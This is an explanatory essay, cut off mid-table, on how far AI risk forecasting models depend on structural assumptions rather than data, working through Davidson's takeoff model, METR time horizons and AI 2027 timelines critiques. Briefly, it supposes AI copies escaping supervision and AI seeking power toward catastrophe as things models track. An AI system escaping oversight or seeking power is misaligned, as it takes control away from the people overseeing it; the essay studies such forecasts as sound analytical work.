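# How Much AI Risk Models Reflect Their Structural Assumptions Versus Their Data

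## What these models are, and how structure differs from data

Mathematical models of AI risk are sets of equations that project the future of AI from present facts and assumptions. Modellers use them to forecast when AI systems will do most of the work of AI research, how fast progress will go after that, and whether people will keep control of the resulting AI. Regulators have started to ask for such work. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced systems to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the code does not define those methods.

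The answer from a model of this kind depends partly on measurements and partly on the equations the modeller chose. Those equations may give much the same answer whatever the measurements are, so anyone judging the model needs to know how much of the answer comes from each.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling more broadly, as scenario building, which traces the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, combined with risk estimation, which assigns them a likelihood and a severity. Models of AI progress and control cover the early part of that path. They usually produce a date, a speed or a trajectory, and linking these to a harm takes further argument.

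### Three families of model

A takeoff model describes how fast AI progress goes once AI does much of AI research, or much of the economy's work. Its inputs are quantities such as the growth of computing power, the number of human researchers and the share of research tasks that AI can already do. Its outputs are dates and speeds. A small example comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do: METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026. Its main equation is

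S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

Here S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ the rate at which it rises, L is human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing power help, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. As f rises, human researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, so the labour on each one, L / (1 − f), rises too. Software then improves faster, and better software raises f further. In the median run, AI does 99% of AI research and development by 2032.

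Kwa regards this as a model of timelines only, because it leaves out what happens when AI has better research judgement than people. The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has 33 parameters to Kwa's eight and also models takeoff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes one of its milestones, the Automated Coder, as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather let its human programmers go than stop using AI to write code.

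A system-dynamics model simulates stocks (amounts that accumulate) and flows (rates that fill or drain them) joined in feedback loops. Jay Forrester developed the method at MIT in the 1950s, at first for factories. In a model of AI, the stocks might be AI capability, knowledge of how to make AI safe, and public trust, and the flows might include research effort and the loss of trust after accidents. The modeller supplies starting levels and rates, and the simulation computes how each stock changes over time. Modellers usually want to know whether one stock, such as the capacity for oversight, keeps up with another. They use the method because it can represent feedback loops. Jackson and colleagues note that standard Bayesian networks, a common risk-analysis tool that links events by conditional probabilities, cannot directly represent such loops.

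A compartmental model divides a population into pools and sets the rates at which members move between pools or multiply. The standard example is the epidemic model that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927, with pools for people who can catch a disease, people who have it and people who have recovered. The outbreak grows only if the rate at which each infected person at first infects others is higher than their recovery rate. For AI, the members could be copies of a system, with pools for copies running under supervision, copies running outside it and copies that have been shut down. From the rates of copying, escape and detection, the model calculates the size of each pool over time and any threshold that separates spread from extinction.

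### Structure, parameters, data and judgement

A model's structure is its variables, the links between them and the mathematical form of those links. Jackson and colleagues call this the architecture, place it before parameter estimation, and say it is difficult to revisit later. A parameter is a number inside an equation, which the modeller measures, fits or chooses by judgement. In Kwa's equation, dividing labour by 1 − f is part of the structure, while the exponent β is a parameter that Kwa lets range from 0.3 to 1.

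Data are observations of the world. Jackson and colleagues sort the evidence for risk models into experimental results such as benchmark scores, historical records such as incident reports, and expert estimates. Expert estimates can be very good, but it is safer to count them as judgement than as data, since two careful people can look at the same benchmark and give different numbers. Most of the numbers in Kwa's model are judgements, which he calls "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking around.

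In practice, new data and new judgements tend to change forecasts together. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. New measurements of new AI systems account for some of the shift, but Kokotajlo also changed his judgement of what an Automated Coder must be able to do, which no benchmark determines. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, and he lowered that to one year because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

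A conclusion follows from the equations when it holds for every parameter value the modeller would allow. In Kwa's model, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it, so no parameter values can produce full automation of AI research. The AI Futures Model uses a similar curve for coding, but its default ceiling is 105%, which means that AI does all of the coding at some level of capability. The two models therefore differ on whether full automation is possible, and this difference does not come from any measurement of AI. Kwa chose his ceiling to be conservative, and he finds the 105% figure "somewhat arbitrary". Uncertainty about which equations are right is structural uncertainty, and wider parameter ranges do not capture it.

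Most conclusions reflect both structure and data. The 2032 date, for example, depends on Kwa's curve and on his guesses, and finding out how much each contributes takes some work.

### The time horizon, and why data are sparse

Several of these models rely on the same measurement, an AI's time horizon. This is the length of task that the AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts AI agents at several times the speed of people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours. An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can do a day of anyone's job, because the tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with automatic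 scoring, and the people METR times lack the background knowledge of a regular employee.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, had each AI attempt every task about eight times, and then fitted a curve for each AI. In a simple form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

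where p is the chance of success, t the time the task takes a person, s the steepness of the curve and h the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Next they plotted the horizons of 12 leading models against release dates. The horizon went from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025, and doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

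This evidence is good by the standards of the field but still thin. Kwa and colleagues saw signs of faster growth from 2024, but had low confidence in the newer trend because it was based on only seven leading models. There are also few long tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230 tasks in the enlarged set, none longer than 30 hours, and reports that the confidence interval on a single model's horizon is often a factor of two in both directions. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

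The measurement of time horizons also depends on structural assumptions. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results, replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success, and fitted the curve again. The estimated horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. This happened because the curve's shape allows almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few real failures there force a shallower slope, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

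The estimated growth rate of time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. Kwa and colleagues explain that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models in the same direction, which leaves the slope unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for them. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady gain in ability would therefore lengthen the horizon quickly over the easier range, which could be mistaken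 for an acceleration of progress.

Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues observe that the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened and that near misses are poorly documented. Kwa wanted to test his model of a milder event, AI automating AI research, by starting it at a past date and comparing its output with what followed. He judged this probably not feasible, because AI did very little of the research before 2025. The first direct signs of this automation are only now appearing. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and on that basis forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown.

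### One equation worked through

Short data series cause the most trouble when two equations give similar values for the years with data but different values afterwards. The standard example is exponential and superexponential growth. Every doubling takes the same time in exponential growth, while in superexponential growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. The forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario made some use of a superexponential curve.

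One equation contains both. Let x be some measure of AI capability that starts at 1, and let it grow according to

x′ = a · x^(1 + b), with a = 0.7 a year.

If b is 0, the growth rate is always 70% of the current level, and the solution is the exponential x = e^(0.7t). If b is above 0, the growth rate itself rises as x rises. Dividing both sides by x^(1 + b) and integrating gives (1 − x^(−b)) / b = a·t, and so

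x = (1 − a·b·t)^(−1/b).

For b = 0.1 this is x = (1 − 0.07t)^(−10). The bracket reaches zero at t = 1/0.07, or about 14.3 years, and x becomes infinite there. Such a date is called a finite-time singularity. The first doubling takes about 11.5 months, and each later one takes 93.3% as long as the one before. Because the intervals shrink by this constant ratio, infinitely many doublings take a total of only 14.3 years. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true by that date.

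After three years the exponential has reached 8.2 and the superexponential curve 10.6. This gap is less than 30%, while the error on a single model's time horizon is often a factor of two. A modeller would also fit a to the data rather than keep it at 0.7 for both curves. If the true curve has b = 0.1, an exponential with a = 0.786 matches it at the start and after three years, and differs from it by at most about 7% in between.

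| Years | Exponential, a = 0.7 | Superexponential, a = 0.7, b = 0.1 | Exponential refitted, a = 0.786 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 33 | 74 | 51 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 170,000 | 2,600 |
| 14 | 18,000 | about 10^17 | 60,000 |

At ten years the refitted exponential is too low by a factor of 65. A forecast can just as easily be too high. If b = −0.1, so that growth gradually slows, x is 6.7 after three years and about 200 after ten. Three years of rough data could fit any of these curves, but their forecasts for year ten range from 200 to 170,000.

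In this equation, b is a parameter to be estimated, like a. A modeller who writes x′ = a·x instead has set b to zero without naming it, and no later estimate of a can correct that assumption. Any value of b above zero produces a singularity, and its exact size only affects when the singularity occurs. With b = 0.01, it moves out to 143 years.

Working models contain the same kind of assumption. The AI Futures Model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. According to Kwa, changing that parameter alone can move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Lifland and colleagues agree that people hold very different views on it and so get vastly different predictions. In August 2026 they said they now prefer to anchor the model on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

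In Kwa's own model, the switch is harder to see. He says his equations make superexponential growth impossible unless the inputs grow that way. Let v be the speed at which gains in capability turn into automation. Once AI does nearly all the tasks, 1 / (1 − f) grows in proportion to S^v. With labour and computing power held fixed, the main equation then becomes S′ proportional to S^(1 − β + vα), which is the equation of the worked example with b = vα − β. Kwa's ranges keep vα below 0.24 and β at 0.3 or more, so b is always negative and growth never runs away. If he had allowed β to fall to 0.2, some runs would have had a singularity. The equation therefore rules out a singularity only in combination with a range that Kwa chose by judgement.

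### When structure is itself evidence

Relying on structural assumptions is not in itself an error. Every forecast beyond the data needs some equation, and there is good reason to trust some of them. Some parts of an epidemic model are simple bookkeeping, such as the rule that a person who leaves one group must enter another or die. Modellers have also used the threshold at which an outbreak starts to grow for a century. That record supports using the same equation in a new case if the new case resembles the old one. Epidemiology cannot establish whether escaped copies of an AI spread the way measles does.

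Theory can help when the data can't settle which curve is right. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. They accept that data alone cannot rule out either their curve or the exponential, so they also argue that recent gains came from training models to reason step by step, and that a new technique tends to bring rapid gains that later level off. This is the right kind of support for a structural assumption, and it can be tested. The models that METR measured next stayed on the fast trend, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2026, which counts against a slowdown in 2025. Kwa has weaker support for his S-shaped automation curve, which he chose because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 100% and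 because its tail matches his intuition.

The first step in checking a model is to list what the modeller measured, what they guessed and what they built into its structure. The next is to work out algebraically what the growth curve implies before any data are used, and then to fit rival curves to the same data. Later checks depend on the type of model. Takeoff models often depend on a threshold above which AI progress speeds up further AI progress, system-dynamics models on which feedback loops the modeller included, and compartmental models on whether any data could determine their rates. After that, it makes sense to vary the inputs and the equations to see which of them change the result, and to compare the model's output with real events where possible. These checks are needed before deciding how much to rely on a result.

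## Listing what a model measures, what it guesses and what it builds in

The first check is an inventory. For every quantity in the model's code, write down where it came from. Four labels cover most cases:

- **Measured:** someone observed the thing itself, such as the computing power that went into the largest training run so far.
- **Carried over:** someone observed something else, such as human brains or wartime factories, and the modeller argues that AI will be similar.
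- **Judged:** the modeller or an expert found the number reasonable.
- **Fixed by form:** the number or relationship is part of an equation, and a user can't change it without rewriting the program.

Many inputs mix measurement, judgement or built-in assumptions, and these should be labelled by their weakest step. If a modeller adjusts a data series by hand and fits a growth rate to it, the growth rate is a judgement. After the inventory is finished, a second list should cover what the modeller left out.

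It is important to read the code as well as the write-up, because the two can differ. Write-ups explain the parameters the modeller worried about, while the fourth kind of quantity often appears only in the code.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds*, contains a good model to practise on because he gave reasons for nearly every number. The research group Epoch AI wrote the program and ran the simulations, as it explains in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The forecasts are now out of date, but later modellers reused much of the model's structure.

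Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means automation would be profitable and organisations could adapt to it within a year. The model's median takeoff time was 2.9 years, with full automation possible in 2043.

The calculation starts with an estimate of how much computing it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train an AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's median was 10^36 FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. He took this from Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecasting framework, which compares AI training with the computation that brains and evolution perform. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

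The gap is how many times more computing full automation needs than 20% automation. Davidson's best guess was 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and he considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

The model then works out how fast AI developers cross the gap. It tracks effective compute, which is

software efficiency × computations per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run.

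Spending grows faster after a "wake-up", when AI can automate 6% of tasks and investors notice. Davidson used past data to estimate how much research spending improves chips and algorithms. Each doubling of cumulative research spending gives about five doublings of computations per dollar for chips, and about 1.25 doublings of efficiency for software.

With human investment alone, effective compute rises by about half an order of magnitude a year, so closing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years. The full model adds delays, which lengthen this to 12 years, and the work that AI does on AI research, which then shortens it to about five.

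That last step uses a standard formula from growth economics. Suppose AI automates a share x of tasks. As in Kwa's model, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, and here that multiplies output by 1/(1 − x). AI can then produce far more than people did on its own tasks, but the tasks still left to people hold back the total. Even with unlimited AI labour, output rises by at most

1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ),

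where ρ is a negative number that sets how badly one scarce task holds up the rest. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 1/(1 − ρ). Davidson chose ρ = −0.5, so the exponent is 3, and automating half of all research tasks multiplies research effort by between 2 and 8.

In the simulations, AI's help made takeoff about 2.5 times faster. Davidson noticed that a simpler calculation gives the same figure. Let u be the share of tasks still left to people. Without AI's help, u falls at a constant speed of 1, so the last 80% of tasks take 0.8 units of time. With AI's help, the speed is 1/u, and the time is the integral of u from 0 to 0.8, which is 0.32. The ratio is 2.5. The only input is the starting point of 20% of tasks automated, which Davidson called fairly arbitrary. The match may be partly luck, since the full model has other effects, some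 of which raise the figure and some of which lower it. But it suggests that much of the speed-up comes from one structural rule, that research effort on each remaining task rises as 1/u.

Davidson finally ran 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations. He redrew any set of parameters which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The simulations also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work, and together these changes shortened the median takeoff to about three years.

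### Sorting the inputs

| Input | Value | Basis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run so far | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Training runs up to 2023 | Measured |
| Returns to hardware research | 5 doublings per doubling of total spending | Past spending and chip performance | Measured |
| Training compute for all cognitive tasks | 10^36 FLOP | Brains and evolution, from Bio Anchors | Carried over |
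| Growth of world spending on AI chips | Doubles every 3 years | Chip sales, factory building times, wartime munitions | Carried over |
| Growth of hardware research spending after wake-up | 17% a year | Past hardware research, US defence and space research | Carried over |
| Gap between 20% and 100% automation | 10,000 times | AI benchmarks, brain size and IQ | Judged |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 doublings per doubling of total spending | Fit to an assumed rate of past progress | Judged |
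| Wake-up point | 6% of tasks | Best guess | Judged |
| Difficulty of substituting between tasks (ρ) | −0.5 | Weakly relevant economic evidence | Judged |
| Computing needed for other shares of tasks | Set powers of the gap | Program code | Fixed by form |
| How hardware and software combine | Multiplied together | Definition of effective compute | Fixed by form |

Only two of these eleven inputs are measurements, and neither provides much evidence about how hard the last tasks are to automate. Davidson's analysis found that takeoff speed depended most on the training requirement, which is carried over from earlier work, and then on the gap, which is a judgment.

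The figure for returns to software research is partly a guess, although Davidson got it by fitting an equation. Most studies of particular fields had found that algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years. Davidson assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years, which he called conservative, for the algorithms that would train a fully capable AI. He combined this with an estimate of spending growth that he called "shaky". A less cautious assumption would have brought full automation forward by two to five years.

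The evidence for the gap is also weak. Davidson guessed how many jumps like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 it would take to cross the gap, which suggested about five orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from human brain size and IQ suggested about two. An outside reviewer objected in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that the gap is between the easiest and hardest tasks for an AI, so progress within a single field, such as the game of Go, is the wrong evidence. The reviewer also thought that the comparisons between brains give only lower bounds. Davidson seemed to average these bounds, when the right method is to take the highest. If the reviewer is right, the gap is probably wider than 10,000 and takeoff slower. The reviewer still expected a faster takeoff than Davidson did, because a new technique might suddenly make AI much more capable, a possibility the model can't represent.

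Multiplying hardware and software together assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large training runs equally. The reviewer pointed to measurements in which transformers, the design behind modern language models, gained more over an older design as training runs grew. If that pattern holds from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, multiplying understates the benefit of this one change by a factor of about 150. This is a long extrapolation from one pair of designs, but no range of values for the existing parameters would have captured such an effect.

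Even the model's output is hard to observe. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020, and he acknowledged in the full *Takeoff speeds report* that most of his measures of AI capability are "not straightforwardly measurable". It is therefore hard to tell when takeoff has started, let alone whether the forecast was right.

New data can still change a model's forecast substantially. In 2025 another forecaster kept Davidson's equations but changed two inputs in the online version, which had predicted full automation in about 2040. The first change used Epoch AI's newer measurements, in which effective compute grew about 12-fold a year rather than 2.5-fold, and moved the date to late 2034. The second, an estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, moved it further, to late 2028. About half of the shift therefore came from measurement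 and half from a judgement that the forecaster admitted was hard to ground in data.

### Where the code and the write-up differ

Some of the differences are small. The main text of the Open Philanthropy report puts the wake-up at 6% of tasks, while a footnote puts it at 3%. According to the report, no parameter in the Monte Carlo run goes outside the range between its "conservative" and "aggressive" values. The instructions in the code repository, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, treat those two values as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would leave a tenth of the draws outside the range. The online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for takeoff, compared with 2043 and 2.9 years in the report. These may be different versions of the model, so anyone quoting a result should say which version produced it.

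A more important difference between the write-up and the code concerns the computing needed to automate each share of tasks. The write-up discusses the requirements for 20% and 100% at length, and the code derives the others from those two. If R is the requirement for 100% and g is the gap, meaning R divided by the requirement for 20%, the code sets the requirement at R/g^(4/7) for 50%, R/g for 20%, R/g^(8.5/7) for 10% and R/g^(9.5/7) for 5%. It interpolates between these points on a logarithmic scale.

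A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum showed what these exponents do. If someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more computing than they had thought, but keeps their estimate for the 20% level, they would raise both R and g by a factor of 1,000.

| Share of tasks | Computing needed, R = 10^36 and g = 10^4 | Computing needed, R = 10^39 and g = 10^7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
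| 50% | 5 × 10^33 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^30 |
| 6% (wake-up) | 5 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^29 |

The requirement for the wake-up falls by a factor of ten, and investment takes off about two and a half years earlier. This change comes entirely from the exponents; none of the new evidence was about easy tasks.

The critic then rewrote these lines so that the requirements below 20% were fixed fractions of the 20% requirement. The wake-up date no longer moved, and takeoff lasted 11 years, compared with 8.6 in Davidson's code. The two versions differed more in another test, which assumed that a new technique makes full automation barely harder than 20% automation. The technique brought full automation forward by a little over a year in Davidson's code and by 3.4 years in the rewritten code.

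Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched closely together above 20%, it is reasonable to expect them to be bunched below it too. This is a fair reason to link the two ranges, and the critic accepted that the rewritten code loses the link, but it does not support these particular exponents. Davidson expected the distance between about 1% and 20% automation to be at least roughly as large as the distance between 20% and 100%. In the original code, even the distance from 0% to 20% is only half the distance from 20% to 100%, in orders of magnitude.

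### Why slower takeoff goes with earlier arrival

One of Davidson's main results was that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff brings full automation earlier. In his runs, shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by three years.

This result follows from the same equations. With R fixed, a wider gap lowers the requirement for every level of automation below 100%. Widening it from 10^4 to 10^6 makes the 20% level 100 times easier to reach and the wake-up about 450 times easier. Investors then increase their spending sooner, AI starts helping with research sooner, and effective compute reaches R sooner. Early automation can only help in this model, so the parameters affect the size of the result but not its direction, which follows from the structure.

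The critic agreed that the equations give this result but did not accept that it holds in the real world, because it depends on changing the gap and leaving everything else alone. Whatever makes the later tasks hard to automate might also make them hold up research more. The critic widened the gap to 10^7, lowered ρ from −0.5 to −1.25, and removed the option of making up for a smaller training run by letting the AI think for longer. Takeoff became slower and full automation came later, even though R had not changed. With the new ρ, automating half of research multiplies effort by at most 3.5, down from 8.

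I think "for a given difficulty" is doing too much work in the original claim.

Davidson's Monte Carlo run partly answers this, because he varied several inputs together, including the training requirement and the gap. But the headline result came from varying one input at a time.

Davidson also replied to a reader who doubted that anyone can predict technical progress from research spending. He said he knew of no better method, and that extending past trends would underestimate progress if spending is about to rise much faster than before. He added that he had used wide ranges because the historical relationship might not hold. This is a reasonable defence of the growth equations, but not of the automation thresholds, which have no historical data behind them.

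### Listing what the modeller left out

Davidson published a list of what his model omits. It has no input for training data, and no delays for putting a newly developed AI to use or for workers moving to new tasks. It also doesn't model why companies invest, which he called a significant weakness. He used his judgment to correct for some of the omissions, adding about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under one year and otherwise making takeoff about 30% longer.

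Leaving a factor out of a model can rule out a whole class of outcomes as well as bias the estimates. Davidson concluded that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless full automation is very hard to achieve, partly because he found it difficult to get any other result from the model. The critic described a world in which easy tasks are automated quickly, a shortage of good data delays the rest, and investors lose interest. Takeoff could then be long even if full automation required only a modest amount of computing. The model can't produce this outcome, so its absence from the results is not evidence against it.

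The model also has a fixed list of tasks, although automation tends to create new ones. Davidson suggested allowing for this by lowering ρ and by counting the new tasks in the training requirement. But the requirement would then depend on which tasks exist when full automation arrives, and therefore on the date the model is supposed to predict. Recording new tasks as missing from the model is better than adjusting a parameter to cover them.

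### GATE

In 2025, Epoch AI released its own model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which covers the whole economy. Investment in AI hardware and research leads to more automation, automation raises output, and the extra output pays for more investment. This fills one of the gaps in Davidson's model, which simply assumes that spending speeds up after the wake-up.

According to Epoch AI (2026), GATE illustrates how growth could become explosive, with over a fifth of the economy's yearly output going back into AI, even when it is uncertain how much work AI can automate. Epoch AI lists calibrating the model with real-world data as further work, so the one-fifth figure should go in the inventory as a consequence of the equations and the chosen parameters. It shows what could happen in an economy that works as the model assumes, and Epoch AI presents GATE as a framework for exploring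 such questions.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the GATE paper in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He thought it handled the loop from AI income to new chip factories better than earlier models. He mainly objected that its assumptions were "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance", whether in speed or in quality. He could not see how the model dealt with AI becoming a better researcher as training runs grow, or with AI greatly speeding up the building of chip factories. He also found no split between computing for research experiments and computing for training and running AI, although he believed experiments used more. In Davidson's model, by contrast, a shortage of computing for experiments can slow software research.

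Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review, skimmed some sections and was unsure whether he had missed something. His most useful observation was that the online version's 95th percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median. He suspected that no change to the settings would close the gap. Anyone can quickly check whether some parameter settings reproduce a view that informed people hold. If none do, the model's structure probably rules that view out, and the modeller should explain why.

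### Adding dates to a risk calculation

Omitting a variable can also change an estimate of risk. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, such as people building advanced AI and the AI seeking power. The calculation includes no dates after the first step, so it can't represent whether people learn to control AI before a catastrophe happens.

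A modeller with a background in health economics added the dates in an entry for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The new version kept Carlsmith's steps but gave each one a duration. The modeller ran it thousands of times, drawing the dates at random from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. Each run ended with whichever of three outcomes came first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe, or a complete solution to alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. The modeller kept the probabilities of the steps at the survey averages so that only the structure would differ.

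The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution in 2060, so a calculation with median dates always puts the solution too late. But about a fifth of responses put the solution first, and the simulation counts those cases.

The new figure isn't clearly better than the old one. Some of the reduction occurs only because another disaster, such as a nuclear war, happened first. The model also makes the strong assumption that alignment is a single event that removes the risk completely, and the modeller admitted to flaws in the survey. Still, about a third of the original estimate depended on leaving out time, and more careful estimates of the six probabilities would not have revealed this. In the version with dates, delaying the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 cut the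 risk roughly in half.

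## Deriving what a growth curve forces, and fitting rival curves

The next two checks after the inventory are to work out algebraically what the growth curve implies and to fit rival curves. Outsiders ran both on the timelines model published with AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The forecasters replied in detail.

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) forecast when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two models extends METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate. It starts in spring 2025 at 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and repeatedly doubles the horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon needed was 1.5 months of work, or about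 250 hours, while Lifland's was 10 years, or 20,000 hours.

The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of about 7 months and a recent one of 3.5. Lifland gave 45% probability to exponential growth after that, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to a gradual slowdown. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The model then makes some smaller adjustments and shortens the whole path to account for AI speeding up research along the way.

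### What the curve forces

Let T0 be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings take T0, then T0(1 − α), then T0(1 − α)², and so on. The first n of them add up to

time for n doublings = (T0/α) · (1 − (1 − α)^n).

The last bracket is below 1 for every n, so the total never exceeds T0/α. With T0 = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, the limit is 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, and every finite horizon arrives before then. This is the superexponential curve from the first section's worked example, with b at about 0.15. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, who published a critique of the model in June 2025, put the year 2030 into the formula and got a complex number.

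Neither the starting horizon nor the target appears in T0/α. The table shows how much they matter on each curve. Its figures are calculated directly from the two formulas, without the research speed-ups and other adjustments, so they are not outputs of the forecasters' simulation.

| Start | Target | Superexponential | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 29 months | 45 months |
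| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours (Lifland) | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 250 hours | 45 months | 206 months |

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed by a factor of 80 about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. That disagreement shifts the predicted date by 28 months on the exponential curve but only 8 on the superexponential one. Errors in the starting horizon also matter less on the superexponential curve. If the true 2025 horizon was half of what METR measured, the exponential curve reaches Jurkovic's target 4.5 months later and the superexponential curve about 1.6 months later.

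The limit depends only on T0 and α. Lifland and Jurkovic gave T0 an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the limit between 25 and 90 months. METR's later data support their central value. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an updated doubling time of 131 days since 2023, or about 4.3 months. No comparable measurement supports the 10% used for α. Halving it to 5% would double the limit from 45 to 90 months, but the April version of the code gave α no range.

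### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The last row of the table comes from a Reddit user's test, which titotal quoted. The user ran the forecasters' code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a value 60 billion times shorter. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved from 2027 to 2035 because more than half of the runs did not use the superexponential curve.

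Lifland first answered that eight years is a large change in a median, then accepted that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gave a fuller answer later in 2025. It ties the ease of a doubling to how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which in effect moves the whole curve to the right.

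A model used this way is very sensitive to its starting point. Extending the same curve backwards from 15 minutes gives a doubling time of about 16 years at 15 nanoseconds, and the climb from there to 15 minutes takes about 160 years.

However, moving the curve does not change the target. Starting from 15 minutes, the horizon still passes a trillion years within 45 months. The forecasters can accept this because they think a sufficiently capable AI would have an infinite horizon. So the nanosecond test shows that the code was wrong for starting points nobody intended to use, but not whether the singularity at the other end of the curve describes anything real.

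### Fitting other curves to the same points

This curve's odd behaviour would matter less if no other curve fitted the data as well. To test this, titotal fitted two curves with three free parameters each to METR's 11 data points. The first was the model's own superexponential curve without research speed-ups, which fitted best with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 4.6 months and an α of 8.4%. In the second, which he called "quadexp", the number of doublings is a quadratic function of time, so growth keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite.

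He found a negligible difference in how well they fitted. Calculating both curves from his parameters shows why, with the longer horizons given in working time:

| Years from the start | Refitted superexponential | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| −2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
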